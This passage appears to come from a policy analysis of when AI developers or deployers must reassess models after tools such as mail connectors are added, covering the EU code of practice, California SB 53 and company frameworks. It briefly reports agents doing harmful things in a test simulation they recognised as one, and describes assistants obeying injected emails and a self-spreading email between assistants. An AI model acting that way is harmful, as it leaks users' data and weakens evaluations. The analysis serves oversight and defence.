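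Choosing between a simulation and the real internet for these tests involves an awkward trade-off. In the joint exercise, agents did harmful things in a simulation, which some of them had recognised as one. AISI's agents were acting on the real internet, and AISI can't yet say to what extent the agents believed it was part of the exercise. A more convincing simulation makes agents less likely to recognise it, but agents that may mistake the real internet for part of an exercise need a barrier that works whatever they believe.

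### What the rules require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is one of two public texts that deal directly with reassessment. Developers can voluntarily use it to meet part of their duties under the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission says they can rely on its safety and security chapter for the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters expected it to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

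The chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a developer to report why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and to update the report if something materially undermines those reasons. Examples include "access to additional tools", a material change in how products integrate the model, and new evidence that the old tests no longer predict real behaviour. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also reads the chapter as applying before a significant update to an existing model.

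The developer may keep any parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate, as the supplier did with its invoice results. The developer's tests must match the tools it expects the model to have, including those in products it plans or knows about. It must also state in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons would no longer hold.

This is close to what the evidence on tools supports, but it applies only to systemic risks. The chapter names four: help with weapons such as biological ones, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and mass manipulation. Other risks count only if they arise from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to affect the EU market significantly. A stolen tax return wouldn't qualify, but an email that spread itself from one assistant to the next across thousands of firms conceivably might.

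California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. The National Law Review lists this duty among those already in effect. The text in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, does not define "substantially modified" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

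Adding a tool might therefore count at one company and not at another. The law's provision on measuring the computing power behind a model lists fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications". That list suggests that a modification means a change to the model itself, and a mail connector doesn't change the model's weights. But a developer could reasonably argue that a model with new powers to act has changed in the way that matters. The stakes are very high, since the law defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

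Under the EU code, a near miss is a reason to update the report. But SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident requires actual harm or a model that deceives its own developer, so it seems to exclude an attempt like the one on the open-source project.

The companies' frameworks also focus on severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability that could cause it, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is organised around risk reports and provides for outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for both SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 relies on the frameworks to define "substantially modified". The laws now influence company documents too, and OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework to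 explain how its practices fit both laws. OpenAI sometimes reassesses after connection. For example, it added an appendix to the Astra card for its always-on agents.

### Developer or deployer

Duties thin out as a model passes from the developer to the company that builds a product on it, and then to the user:

| Change | Who makes it | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the model | Developer | Reassessment before release, if material | New report, if substantial |
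| Adding a mail connector to the developer's own product | Developer | The same, with tools as a named example | Depends on the developer's framework |
| Adding "send" to the office assistant | Supplier | Nothing for the supplier, and the developer acts only if it has grounds to think its reasons no longer hold | Nothing |
| Connecting the payroll folder | Accountant | Nothing in practice | Nothing |

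SB 53 counts a model as deployed once the developer makes it available for others to use or combine with other software, so the law mostly doesn't cover what they combine it with later. It also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model materially contributed. If an assistant obeys a stranger's email and a carelessly granted permission lets it send the message, both sides could dispute for years whether the model materially contributed. Data-protection or contract law may still make the supplier or the accountant's firm liable after a leak, but that liability doesn't specify what to test beforehand.

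One argument for holding developers responsible is that only they can retrain the model, run it without its safeguards and see attacks across thousands of products. One thorough test by the developer also saves every supplier from running a worse one. If suppliers and their customers bear all the losses, the developer has less reason to pay for making the model more resistant to attack.

However, the developer often never sees the combination of tools that creates the danger. It can't test every mixture of mailboxes, folders and payment tools, and the EU code reflects this by limiting the matching of tools to integrations the developer plans or knows of. The supplier also controls the easiest protections, such as read-only access. A developer liable for every product might stop selling tool access to small companies.

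The deployer's side has the better argument about who should test a combination, because only the supplier has the assembled product to test. But in the car industry, where each company answered for its own part, the flaws turned up where different suppliers' parts met. The supplier also can't do its share if the developer changes the model without warning. A workable division would make whoever changes something responsible for retesting it. The developer would announce model changes, keep the old version running long enough for suppliers to retest, and publish attack results separately for each kind of tool.

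An accountant can't run 300 injection attacks before she connects the payroll folder to her agent. Instead, the supplier can have the harness block any combination of tools and data that nobody has tested. If she adds the folder, the agent can't send email until someone has tested it with that access.
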